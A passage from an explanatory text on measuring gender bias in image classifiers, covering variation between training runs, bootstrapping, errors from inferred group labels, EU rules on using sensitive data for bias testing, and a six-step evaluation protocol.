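Whether bias appears to rise or fall can also depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the high-risk rates of two groups fell from 44% and 21% to 35% and 13%, the ratio would rise from 2.1 to 2.7, but the gap would shrink from 23 points to 22. The directional measure, which uses differences, would then show a slight reduction in bias. Both measures are reasonable, but an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

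### Variation between training runs

Training involves chance. A *random seed* fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples, and two seeds can lead to equally accurate networks that make different mistakes. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*. Standard training rewards accuracy, so it keeps accuracy similar between runs but does little to keep bias similar.

Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated this with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They trained three types of network, five times each, to predict whether annotators had labelled a face as "young" or as having a "big nose", and measured how far gender affected the predictions. The three types ranked consistently by precision, but their confidence intervals overlapped for amplification and for differences in false positive rates, so five runs were too few to show which type was fairer. Changing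 how far common combinations, such as young women, outnumbered rare ones did have an effect that was clearly distinguishable from the noise.

Suppose five runs of one model give amplification scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6 points. The average is 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.73 points. A developer who trained the model once might have published 0.1 or 1.6, and could have concluded that it amplifies bias less or more than another model, depending on the run.

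Many researchers have not reported this uncertainty. Wang and Russakovsky searched three leading conferences for papers on fairness published from 2015 onwards and took the first 25 results from each. Error bars applied to 48 of these papers, and 25 of the 48 gave at least one fairness result without them. They counted a paper among the 25 even if it averaged its result over several runs, since an average alone does not show how much the runs differed. The survey dates from 2021, and practice may have changed since.

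Repeated training does not capture the chance variation that comes from which photographs happen to be in the test set. An evaluator can estimate that variation by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score for each. This works even when the evaluator cannot retrain the model.

Variation between runs can also be useful, because a developer can choose the run with the least amplification from several that are equally accurate. That run's low amplification score is probably partly luck, so the developer needs to confirm it on new photographs.

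### Knowing who belongs to which group

To measure how much gender affects predicted labels, an evaluator has to know the gender of each person in the test set. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that people would ideally supply this information themselves.

Using another model to guess people's groups is cheaper but distorts the result. If a test has equally many women and men and the second model misclassifies 10% of each, every measured gap shrinks by a fifth. A gap of 50 points in the data looks like 40, and a gap of 80 points in the predictions looks like 64, so the measured amplification is 24 points instead of 30. This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the label. If the second model tends to classify people in kitchens as women, it can create an association between women and cooking that neither the data nor the tested model contains.

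Using real group labels can raise legal problems. European data-protection law gives extra protection to *special categories* of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on this list, so a developer can test for gender bias under the ordinary rules for personal data, which is easier than testing for racial bias.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, the ones under its strictest rules, to look for harmful biases in their data and correct them. Article 10(5) originally let only these providers use special categories of data to do so, and only in exceptional cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its stated reason is that harmful bias can also arise in these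 other systems, for example in tools that score applications for public permits.

The permission is now in a new article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives its wording. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy.
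- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions may hinder good testing. An organisation that has deleted its group labels will find it harder to check the next version of a model, and the ban on access by other parties could make outside verification difficult. For systems that are not high-risk, the article permits testing for bias but does not require it.

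According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that any extension be strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the test of strict necessity, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, concludes that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data. It also notes that the high-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law will now apply only from August 2028. Providers of such systems can therefore use sensitive data to prepare for a duty that does not yet apply to them.

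The general data-protection rules may also change. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a separate proposal that would add a legal ground for sensitive data in AI systems where removing it is not feasible. The wider package is not yet law, but the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as Rudl (2026) reports in the netzpolitik.org series *Digitaler Omnibus*.

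### A short protocol

An evaluator who has group labels can test a classifier in six steps:

1. **Data rates.** Before looking at any predictions, choose a reference rate and write down the reason. For amplification, calculate how common each label is within each group in the training data, and check that the test data have similar rates. If the labels may be biased, find out who assigned them and how.
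2. **Prediction rates by group.** Calculate the same rates for the predictions, one label at a time. Add the false positive and false negative rates for each group. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men and rates near 50%, chance alone gives a gap a margin of about 4.4 points either way.
3. **Threshold.** Compare the yes-or-no predictions with the average probabilities in each group, and repeat the test at other thresholds that someone might realistically use. Choose any new threshold on separate data.
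4. **Repeated runs.** Train the model at least five times with different seeds and publish the interval as well as the average. If retraining is impossible, bootstrap the test set and state that the interval leaves out variation between runs.
5. **Matched comparisons.** Compare women and men who have the same true label and similar surroundings. If a 10-point gap falls to 2 points, the surroundings probably explain most of it. For an image generator, match the wording of the training captions to the prompts.
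6. **Perturbation tests.** Alter one feature at a time, such as the objects or the background, and record how the rate changes for each group in percentage points. Include an alteration that should make no difference, such as a small change in brightness, to see how much the scores move anyway.
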